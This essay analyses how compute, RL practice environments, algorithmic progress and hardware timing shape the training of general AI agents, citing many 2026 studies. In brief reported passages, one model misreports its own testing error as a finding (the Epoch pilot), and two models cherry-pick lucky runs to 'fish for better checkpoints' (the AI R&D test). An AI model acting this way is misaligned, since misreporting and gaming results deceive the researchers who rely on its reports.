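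However, the robot learns the simulator's physics, including its mistakes. To hold a 1 kg object between two fingers, each finger has to press with at least 9.8/(2μ) newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. Suppose the simulator sets μ at 0.5 but the real value is 0.4. A robot that learns to grip as gently as possible will press with 9.8 newtons. The real object needs 12.3, so the robot will drop it every time. Further training in the same simulator brings its grip closer to 9.8 newtons.

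The usual remedy is to vary the physics during training. If the friction coefficient μ ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, a robot that has to succeed every time learns to press with 16.3 newtons. It will then hold the real object, but it may crush a fragile one. The developer also has to guess what to vary. *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot whose left ankle joint has worn by 0.2 millimetres after 1,200 hours of use.

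*Fifty Failures a Day* calls the gap between simulation and reality a key barrier to using robots in industry, and says contact between objects causes particular trouble. More compute can narrow part of that gap, because more detailed simulations usually take more arithmetic, but somebody still has to measure physical details such as the wear in a robot's ankle. Chips can therefore give robots a lot of simulated practice, and real-world tests are needed to find out how much of it is useful.

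### What general models already do in science

General-purpose models have produced useful science without anyone training an agent from scratch in each field. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that these models could design proteins with reasoning and ordinary code. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 candidates tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, including at least one for each target.

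The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported 19%, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. In a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a required feature, OpenAI's latest internal model met the requirements in 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

Anthropic reports similar success with Claude, which it says designed working protein binders for 14 of 15 targets (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*). Most of the individual designs could still have failed. If each design has a 10.9% chance of binding, there is a 90% chance that at least one of 20 designs for a target will bind.

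These results weaken the claim that every science needs its own huge RL run. OpenAI used the laboratory to test finished designs, and a few hundred tests were enough to find binders. The models could draw on decades of published biology, so we can infer little about a field with no such record. We also can't tell whether compute or better methods explain the results, because the model that beat RFdiffusion on the computer test is unreleased.

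The case for compute is strongest in mathematics, which has a long written record and fast, reliable checks, so a developer can use chips to generate and check millions of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and has helped solve long-standing open problems. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. But a proof of a famous conjecture gives little evidence of how an agent would learn a subject in which each check takes a week.

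### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI has tested how well models do its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get and had one attempt without human help.

In the October round, the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the criteria they missed may be the hardest. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the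 models.

In November, Epoch AI tested six recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tie for the lead on its index of benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2 in this test despite their similar index scores, so benchmark scores are an unreliable guide to this kind of work.

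The pattern fits Dwarkesh Patel's argument, since no automatic check can detect when a model has misread its own experiment. R&D World describes a similar weakness in agents that spent six days on research with budgets of $3,000. They wrote code and ran experiments competently but kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected their papers. But neither test varied the models' training compute or practice environments, so neither can show that a lack of suitable practice caused these failures.

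Models are also improving at work that no program can grade. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how well agents complete real freelance projects, such as architecture and video editing, as judged by people. The best agent completed 15.8% of them to a professional standard in July 2026, up from 2.5% when the benchmark appeared. Some of that gain may have come from better software around the models. Epoch AI has removed basic chart-making from its own test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. Epoch's test therefore covers only work that is still hard for models, which makes their lack of success on it less surprising.

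## Can better algorithms be found without more compute?

Researchers can find some better algorithms on a single chip. But several of the most valuable advances in language-model pretraining helped much more in large runs than in small ones, so a developer without a large computer could have missed or undervalued them. It is much less certain that this is true of RL.

### Improvements that grow with scale

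Researchers can express an algorithm's value as a compute-equivalent gain. If the old algorithm needs 3×10^20 FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new one needs 10^20, the gain is 3. If an algorithm is scale-independent, its gain is the same in every run, so one small experiment is enough to measure it, whereas the gain of a scale-dependent algorithm changes with the size of the run.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, describes one advance that helped even small models and another that became important only in large ones. Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still common in large models. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a language model needs for looking back at earlier text. Its benefits weren't obvious when it appeared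 in 2019 because researchers tested it mostly on small models, which had memory to spare. It became important once models grew large enough for memory to run short.

Josephson's team tested several improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation and two other scale-independent improvements together reduced the training compute needed by a factor of about 3.5, while multi-query attention saved none. Josephson estimates that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduces it by a factor of 10 to 50 in large runs, and attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to scale-dependent advances. Nearly all of those advances were the transformer and its derivatives, so any general conclusion about scale-dependent advances rests largely on one invention.

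Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses measurements from a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The transformer's gain over the LSTM, the design it replaced, was about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 28 at 10^17. The paper extrapolates this to 91 at the compute used when the transformer appeared in 2017. The gain therefore roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

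By these figures, a researcher with very little compute could still have discovered the transformer, since a sixfold gain is easy to notice, but would have underestimated the gain. The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text is a better example of an advance that needs scale. At 10^20 FLOP it was about as good as the rule it replaced, so a single run of that size could not have shown its advantage, which is at least tenfold at the scale of the leading models.

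The paper also estimates how much algorithms would have improved if compute had stayed fixed. From 2017 to 2025, they became about 21,400 times more efficient at the growing scale of the largest runs, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, they became only 155 times more efficient, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the switch to the transformer.

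Small experiments can mislead in other ways. The paper found that a set of scale-independent improvements gave a gain of only 1.3x together, though multiplying their separate gains would give 3.5x. Forethought also cites evidence that filtering out low-quality training text helps in small runs but hurts in large enough ones.

Forethought argues that scale makes good algorithms easier to recognise. A new method might save a fifth of the compute in a small run, a difference that careful tuning of the old method can hide, but 99% in a large run, where even a bad implementation will look impressive. By this argument, developers with more compute need less skill to find the same algorithm.

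Josephson reports an objection from Tom Davidson, a researcher, that developers can extrapolate from a series of smaller runs. Davidson adds that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments are now close to the size of the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading developer may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which is a lot by the standards of a few years ago. If both are right, finding scale-dependent algorithms takes substantial compute, but far less than training a leading model.

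### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Both accounts measure gains in how well a model predicts text. Josephson leaves RL out, and notes that research on later training stages often uses smaller models and many more experiments. Forethought thinks RL with verifiable rewards probably depends on scale, because a small model succeeds too rarely to learn much and stops improving at a lower level. But it calls the question "deeply uncertain", since nobody has measured how the gain from an RL algorithm changes with compute.

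That measurement would be difficult because much of RL's value may come from better performance on tasks unlike the ones in training, and there is no agreed way to measure such performance. RL is also the last stage of training, so its results depend on every earlier choice of data and training.

RL experiments give mixed evidence on whether small runs are enough to find better algorithms. Khatri and colleagues found that some design choices looked worse in short runs but reached a higher performance ceiling in long ones. Wei and colleagues found that critics saved compute in small runs but lost that advantage in large ones. On Atari, however, researchers cut the amount of experience agents need by a factor of about 500, using experiments that were tiny compared with language-model training. At least for agents that learn from scratch, a lack of giant computers hasn't prevented large algorithmic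 gains.

An algorithm's value can also differ between pretraining and RL, so a test based only on pretraining can miss benefits in RL. Multi-query attention saved no training compute in Josephson's test, but it helps a model generate text faster. In the RL stage of Olmo 3, generating text took about eight times as long as the matching updates.

Outside researchers can't easily check what happens at the largest scale. Lambert (2026) reports in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that the RL stage for one model, Beam, ran on 10,500 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips for four weeks. That is about 7 million chip-hours, 70 times as many as Khatri and colleagues used in their longest run, and on newer chips. If some RL algorithms are only useful at that scale, very few organisations could discover this.

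### What the search costs

Most of developers' spending on research compute goes on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI covers 2024. For the two Chinese companies, it combined spending figures from their stock-market filings with estimates of what their released models cost to train:

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
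| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Epoch AI can't say how the rest was split among experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models, so the share used to search for better algorithms is unknown. Generating synthetic data, for instance, takes a lot of compute but doesn't test any new method.

These are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

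If finding better algorithms costs much more than copying them, companies behind the leaders should spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Excluding the final runs of its video models would lower MiniMax's share to about 12%, though that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on those models. Three companies are too few to establish whether the prediction holds.

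A developer might pay a lot for an algorithm that makes training cheaper. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, so a method that halved their cost would have saved $250 million in that year alone. A $100 million search for such a method would have been worth it, even though the search would have used a fifth as much compute as all those final runs.

### Why PPO has lasted a decade

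PPO dates from around 2016, and researchers still use variants of it for games, robots and language models. One explanation is that nobody has found anything much better. *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* (Vinitsky, 2026) argues instead that better methods exist but researchers can't tell which ones they are.

He argues that hardly anyone cares about Atari scores themselves. Publishing a higher score implies that the method will also help on some other problem, which the reader has in mind and the researchers have never seen. Computer vision had an easier time because its main benchmark, ImageNet, was interesting in its own right and resembled many practical problems. RL has no equivalent, so an improvement on Atari gives readers little reason to expect the same improvement elsewhere.

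PPO avoids this problem because it has already worked in so many settings. A few other ideas, such as GRPO and tree search, have also become standard, and Vinitsky says each did so by being part of a major breakthrough. Few new algorithms can be part of one, however good they are.

Results in Craftax show how hard it is to attribute an improvement to the algorithm. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes a PPO agent that earned 71% of the maximum reward after 20 billion steps. Zheng and colleagues' A2C agent had earned 54% after 135 billion frames. PPO might be the better algorithm, but differences in the agents' networks and tuning could also explain the gap.

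Random variation makes the problem worse. Suppose an algorithm's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a new method is truly 5 points better. With five runs of each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 12.6 points, which is too large to detect the improvement reliably. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points takes 128 runs of each. Vinitsky cites work showing that even 50 runs can be too few.

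His preferred remedy is to test every algorithm on a very large number of benchmarks and keep the changes that improve the overall ranking. He acknowledges that this takes a lot of compute. Comparing two methods on 60 games, with 50 runs of each method per game, takes 6,000 runs. At 10^17 FLOP per run, that is 60 times the compute of Zheng and colleagues' record Craftax run. For language models, repeating one of Khatri and colleagues' 16,000-GPU-hour runs 50 times would take 800,000 GPU-hours, about twice what they used for their whole study.

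Faster software reduces the compute needed to test algorithms. Vinitsky recommends PufferLib, a project that rewrites game environments in efficient code. But it mainly helps algorithms that spend most of their time playing rather than on updates, so it could bias the comparison towards methods like PPO. Even tests on a thousand games may provide little evidence about the problem the reader cares about.

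Vinitsky offers this as a theory and doesn't test it. If he is right, the limit is the ability to compare ideas, rather than the supply of ideas or the compute for a final run. Better experimental practice could improve that ability with little extra compute, and more compute could improve it further. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a single ranking of methods wouldn't be enough, since the best method changed with batch size and task length.

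### AI researchers with one chip

Choosing experiments well might reduce the compute needed to find better algorithms. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose experiments well on eight unpublished research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed model wrote the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

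The standard for each task was the best attempt by any of 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding model. If a model reaches the best human's final score in 20 GPU-hours and the human took 40, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, averaged 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied a lot between tasks.

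The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring compute, has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent progress has therefore been faster in how quickly models reach a good result than in how good their final results are.

Opus 5.5 was also much cheaper than a human expert. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while one by an expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Forty hours on the chip costs about $100, so compute was a small part of the cost of human research on these tasks.

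Models may also need less compute for experiments if they think longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, write up to 200,000 tokens while each experiment ran, it became about 1.4 times as efficient with experimental compute. But the total cost rose by 53%, and the efficiency estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain. This approach replaces compute for experiments with compute for reasoning, so it still needs chips.

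None of the models invented anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by how new their methods were, and none contained a component missing from the existing literature. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either, and 92% of their submissions used or combined known methods without changing them. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and compute for invention, or the tasks may not have required it.

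The tasks were also easy to score. When the researchers hid the scoring rule in four of them, since it is often unknown in real research, the efficiency of two models fell by half or more. With only four tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant, but it fits Vinitsky's view that progress depends on knowing what counts as better. Models were worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

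TasteVal's small budget limits what it can show about algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. An H100 running at full speed for 40 hours performs about 1.4×10^20 FLOP, close to the point where the Chinchilla rule had no advantage over the old one. Even a researcher who excels at TasteVal could not detect such an improvement within that budget.

### Reinventing a published method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) set a harder test. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for training a model after pretraining, and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours. They judged the results against SDPO, a recent method designed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

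GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, and Fable 5's did not improve performance. Sol's method would have scored 35% on a generous reading, but it slowed training and seems to be copied from earlier work. Both models repeated nearly identical runs and kept the luckiest results, which Fable 5 described in its notes as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". Extra compute can therefore make a useless method look better if nobody checks the work.

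Each model had 75 times as many GPU-hours as a TasteVal attempt and did much worse, but the two tests measure different things. In TasteVal, a researcher can do well by choosing and combining known methods, and the human standard is the best of a few attempts under the same limits. Owen and Bye asked models for a new method, required them to write and run their own code, and compared the results with a published success. Many human projects fail and never become papers, and no human team was given the same 3,000 GPU-hours and instructions.

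GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, but it still scored below the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and abandoned it after several bad results. So even when these models knew of a good idea, they had trouble making it work and recognising that it was worth pursuing.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in models' research proposals. It gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of human research but were far behind on concrete approaches. However, the comparison measures how well models predict what people will publish rather than how good their ideas are, so a valuable proposal could score badly because nobody else had thought of it.

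### Faster research inside a developer

AI can speed up research a great deal without inventing new methods, because much of the work is tuning, combining and testing old ones. METR studied this at Anthropic in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought research done by AI probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

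In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold requires progress to double in speed, plausibly because of AI and not because of faster growth in compute or other inputs. If Cotra is right, that is good evidence that better research can speed up progress without a matching increase in chips. It wouldn't show that research could do so with a fixed number of chips, since the AI systems doing the research and their experiments both run on chips.

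Three researchers at smaller AI companies were more doubtful about how far this could go. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel asked John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill what technical obstacle could prevent superintelligence by 2036. Schulman, who led the work on human feedback behind ChatGPT, pointed to models' weak judgment. He said a model may write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times more productive, because the tasks it does badly still limit the pace of the work. Millidge mainly worried that models might excel at every benchmark and still fail to generalise to the real world.

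O'Neill questioned whether transformers trained with RL are close to the best learner that could run on a chip. If the current design has a low limit and AIs built on it can't invent a better one, progress could stall no matter how many copies are running. That would contradict a common expectation he described, that once AI is slightly better than people at research, running millions of copies will overcome every other bottleneck.

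*我们距离RSI还有多远？* (张), a Chinese news summary of the conversation, reports that all three participants still found a tenfold rise in researchers' productivity plausible within two years. It also describes O'Neill's distinction between research with a clear score to improve and research whose goal nobody can specify in advance. His example of the second kind was the shift from DeepMind's attempt to reach intelligence through games to Alec Radford's choice, at OpenAI, to train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. O'Neill thinks that choice came from human intuition, and that nobody knows whether AI can make a similar leap.

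## Does it pay to wait for better hardware?

A developer who can't afford a training run today could wait, because the same money will buy more compute later. If only the hardware improves, waiting is worthwhile for runs that would take more than about two and a half years on today's chips, but leading developers usually train a model for only a few months. Better algorithms give a stronger reason to wait, but they arrive only if somebody keeps doing the research.

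### The waiting rule

Suppose a job would take D years on the best machine a fixed budget can buy today. Hardware improves at a rate g, so a machine bought after s years is e^(gs) times as fast. If the buyer then keeps that machine until the job is done, the job finishes after

s + D·e^(−gs)

years. The first term is the wait and the second is the run. Waiting one extra day delays the start by a day and shortens the run by g·D·e^(−gs) days. For a long job, that saving is more than a day at first, but it shrinks as the wait goes on. The two effects balance when the run would take exactly 1/g years, so the buyer should wait until then and start. If the run already takes less than 1/g years, the buyer should start at once. The best wait is therefore

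s = (1/g)·ln(gD)

If speed doubles every two years, g is about 0.35 and 1/g is about 2.9 years. The best time to start a job that would take ten years on today's machines is 3.6 years from now, when machines are 3.5 times as fast. The run then takes 2.9 years and finishes 6.5 years from now, three and a half years sooner than if it had started today. Starting a year too early or too late adds only about two months. Shorter jobs gain much less from waiting. For a four-year job, the best wait is 11 months, which saves two months.

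Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out this rule, partly as a joke, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that speed doubles every 18 months, which makes 1/g about 26 months. A researcher with a 40-month calculation could then wait two years, buy a new computer and still finish as soon as if they had started immediately. For a 41-month job, the best wait is one year, and the researcher finishes about three months earlier than without waiting. *Simulations* (2012) gives the same formula for physicists but warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

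### How long a training run should last

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the same reasoning to AI. They imagined a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline T, who wants as much compute as possible before the deadline. A run that starts at time s gets an amount proportional to

e^(gs)·(T − s)

This is largest when T − s = 1/g, so the best run length is again 1/g. By their 2022 estimate, performance per dollar was doubling about every two and a half years, which gives a run of 3.6 years.

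A later start also lets the developer use better algorithms. The growth rates for hardware and algorithms add together, so the best length for a training run becomes 1 divided by their sum. Sevilla and colleagues used an older estimate that algorithms had become 44 times more efficient over seven years, which reduced the best length to 1.2 years. Including the growth of training budgets reduced it further, to 6.5 months.

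Rising budgets are a reason to wait only if the developer can't add chips during a run. Otherwise the developer can start now and spend new money on the same run. Better algorithms are harder to add, since the developer may not be able to change the training recipe after the run starts. In an analysis added in 2026, Sevilla and colleagues conclude that a developer who can add chips but not change the recipe should train for at most about 10 months.

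Epoch AI has since updated the estimate using growth rates of 3-fold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware. The sum is now ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40, which puts the limit at 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. The training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year and, on that trend, would reach the limit around May 2027, with a plausible range from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute, so developers would then need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

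Algorithms account for nearly four fifths of the combined growth rate in this calculation, so a developer who follows the rule is waiting mostly for better algorithms rather than better chips.

### How fast hardware is improving

The right value of g depends on whether the developer's budget can grow. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the compute in all the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Signs of further slowing since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock of AI compute grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to Epoch AI's figures from January 2026.

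Much of this growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending must be rising by nearly 70% a year. A developer with a fixed budget benefits only from the 49%, which makes 1/g about two and a half years. Using the nine-month doubling time instead would make 1/g 13 months, and the developer would wait for chips it couldn't afford.

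Price-performance also improves in jumps. It rose by only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone who waited through 2023 therefore gained much less than someone who waited through the following year and a half.

A single developer's compute can grow faster than the world's if the developer takes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's grew threefold. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their combined share kept growing by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production.

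RL may benefit more from better hardware than these figures suggest. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew only 2.6-fold. Writing text for customers and generating practice episodes put similar demands on a chip, so the cost of generating episodes may be falling faster than the cost of a FLOP.

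### When a general agent might become affordable

The earlier budgets for training one agent in a thousand domains were 8×10^25 FLOP with short attempts and 8×10^27 FLOP with long ones. These would take as much chip time as pretraining runs of about 2×10^26 to 6×10^26 FLOP and 2×10^28 to 6×10^28 FLOP, respectively.

The largest estimate for any released model is now about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. That is nearly twice the figure for Grok 4. The smaller budget fits within a run of that size, so a leading developer could already afford it. The larger budget needs 20 to 60 times as much, and the date when it becomes affordable depends on how fast the largest runs grow:

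| Growth in the largest training run | Larger budget becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| 4.3-fold a year, the trend for notable models since 2010 | Late 2028 to mid-2029 |
| 2.5-fold a year, the growth in chip sales | Late 2029 to early 2031 |
| 1.49-fold a year, with better chips but flat spending | 2034 to early 2037 |

These dates start from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026. They assume that algorithms stay the same, that the developer devotes the whole run to RL and that enough good tasks exist. Nesov's forecast that the next level of compute will arrive in 2029–2031 matches the middle row. The record for computing capacity in one data centre has grown faster than that row assumes, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

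The starting point is also uncertain, because about half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate. If a developer used all the compute the Abilene data centre could supply for one run, the dates in the middle row would be about a year and a half earlier.

Better algorithms could have as much effect as higher spending. If RL became three times more efficient each year, a developer with flat spending could afford the larger budget between late 2028 and mid-2029, the same dates as in the top row. But the threefold figure comes from pretraining, and nobody has measured the rate for RL.

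The waiting rule also gives the best starting date for a developer that won't increase its spending. If GPT-6 Astra took three months to train, which is a guess, a run with the larger compute budget would take 5 to 15 years on the same chips. With price-performance rising by 49% a year, the developer would finish soonest by waiting 1.7 to 4.5 years before starting, and would take about 4 to 7 years in total. For the 5-year run, waiting saves less than a year.

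### Why growth may slow

Money is the nearest limit. According to a June 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Total capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, fourfold annual growth would require that spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

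The physical limits are harder to date. Epoch AI estimates that a 1.1-gigawatt data centre costs about $35 billion. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the power used by the state of New York. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes shortages that extend to chip factories. TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more.

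Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and each new generation would be better than the last. But if chips improved more slowly, the case for waiting would be weaker. If speed doubled every four years instead of every two, the best wait for a ten-year job would still be more than three years, but waiting that long would save only one year instead of three and a half.

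### What the rule leaves out

Developers don't seem to time their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 project by a student working with Epoch AI, examined 95 training runs. None lasted longer than six months, which is within nearly all the limits that Sevilla and colleagues had calculated. But the average run used a chip design about two and a half years old, which roughly halved the compute per dollar. The rule also implies that longer runs should use worse hardware because they start earlier, but the data showed no such pattern. Members of the open research group EleutherAI said jumps in hardware are too unpredictable for researchers to plan around.

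An Epoch AI researcher replied that the calculation still gives a sensible upper limit. The researcher wrote that, in practice, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

One reason the rule fits poorly is that it requires the buyer to keep the same machine throughout. A developer can save a partly trained model and continue on newer chips. If the developer in the ten-year example always trained on the newest hardware, it could start at once and finish after

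ln(1 + gD)/g = 4.3 years

compared with 6.5 years for one who waits and then buys a single machine. Constant replacement would cost more than one purchase, but a developer who rents can get much the same effect by spending a steady amount each month. Some RL runs can also build on finished work, as Cursor's did when it kept the same pretrained model.

Renting creates a different incentive. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer with a fixed budget should wait until just before the deadline, then rent a huge number of chips for a short time. This suits RL badly because so much of it has to happen in sequence. The plan also depends on falling prices, but by May 2026 hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year, because Anthropic, OpenAI and others were competing for supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates, with a lot of uncertainty,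 that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it is growing 3.4-fold. If that continues, customers may be using the chips that developers were waiting to rent for training.

Waiting also means giving up income. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about a 90-fold increase in annual terms, whereas a 49% annual improvement in price-performance multiplies what a dollar buys by only 3.3 over three years. Much of the extra money came from investors rather than from sales of earlier models, but they would hardly have invested so much in a company that was waiting for better chips.

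Smaller runs also teach developers things they need to know for larger ones. If a recipe is unstable, as Khatri and colleagues' first one was, it is much better to find out in a small run than in one that costs billions of dollars.

A developer can lose to competitors by waiting too long or by starting too early. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* recalled the Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all of human DNA. By the commenter's account, a rival with a faster method pushed the public project into adopting it, and the two completed a first draft at about the same time. The rival caught up despite starting later, and the public project avoided losing by changing methods partway through.

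### Postponing a run or postponing research

The formula assumes that g continues while the developer waits. That is roughly true of hardware for a developer who buys chips from someone else. But algorithms improve because researchers work on them, so if every developer stopped research to wait for better hardware, the algorithmic part of g would fall to zero.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls in language models. They put the halving time at 6 to 8 months, or roughly a three- to fourfold gain each year. Researchers made those gains while their computers were growing, however, and the previous estimates for a fixed amount of compute were lower, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months. The table applies these rates to the same ten-year job:

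| What improves during the wait | Best wait | Job finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only, doubling every 2 years | 3.6 years | 6.5 years |
| Algorithms only, doubling every 13 months | 2.9 years | 4.5 years |
| Algorithms only, tripling every year | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |
| Hardware doubling every 2 years and algorithms tripling every year | 1.8 years | 2.5 years |

The job takes 6.5 years if research stops and hardware keeps improving, but 4.5 years if hardware is frozen and research continues, even at the slower rate. So a developer who believes these rates can sensibly postpone one very large run but should not postpone research.

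The slower rate may not last, because it depends almost entirely on the transformer. If RL algorithms improved more slowly than hardware, the hardware row would show the earliest finish.

A developer that postpones its largest training run still has reason to do medium-sized ones. Research also needs chips, and these runs give the developer something to sell.

### Which strategy suits which beliefs

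Pure waiting is best for a buyer with a fixed budget, a very long job, nothing to sell in the meantime and no rival to beat. A university group with a grant may be in that position, much like the Arizona astronomers. The buyer must also believe that existing algorithms are good enough and that chips will keep improving. Few commercial developers meet all these conditions.

A developer should scale up now if it thinks its current method is far below its performance limit, where extra compute helps most, and it has enough good tasks to train the agent on. Since training runs usually take months, not years, better hardware is no reason to delay them. The risk is that the method levels off sooner than expected, after the developer has bought expensive chips that lose value as better ones appear.

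If the current method is close to its ceiling, or if useful tasks will always take millions of tokens, the money should go to algorithms first. A method that needed 20 to 60 times less compute would make the larger budget affordable immediately. Researchers have reduced the amount of play needed to learn Atari games by more than that, though it took years and partly relied on more compute per frame. Nobody can predict when such a discovery will come, and a developer who spends everything looking for one may not find it and have no money left for chips.

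Building environments makes sense for a developer who believes it would soon run out of useful training tasks for extra chips. If compute per dollar grows 49% a year, compute that costs $1 billion today will cost about $670 million in a year, so a developer with a fixed budget could buy environments first and chips later. The case for doing so is clearest for laboratories. It is less certain for software environments, because AI may soon write them much more cheaply, and models can outgrow a set of tasks before the developer has bought the chips to use it.

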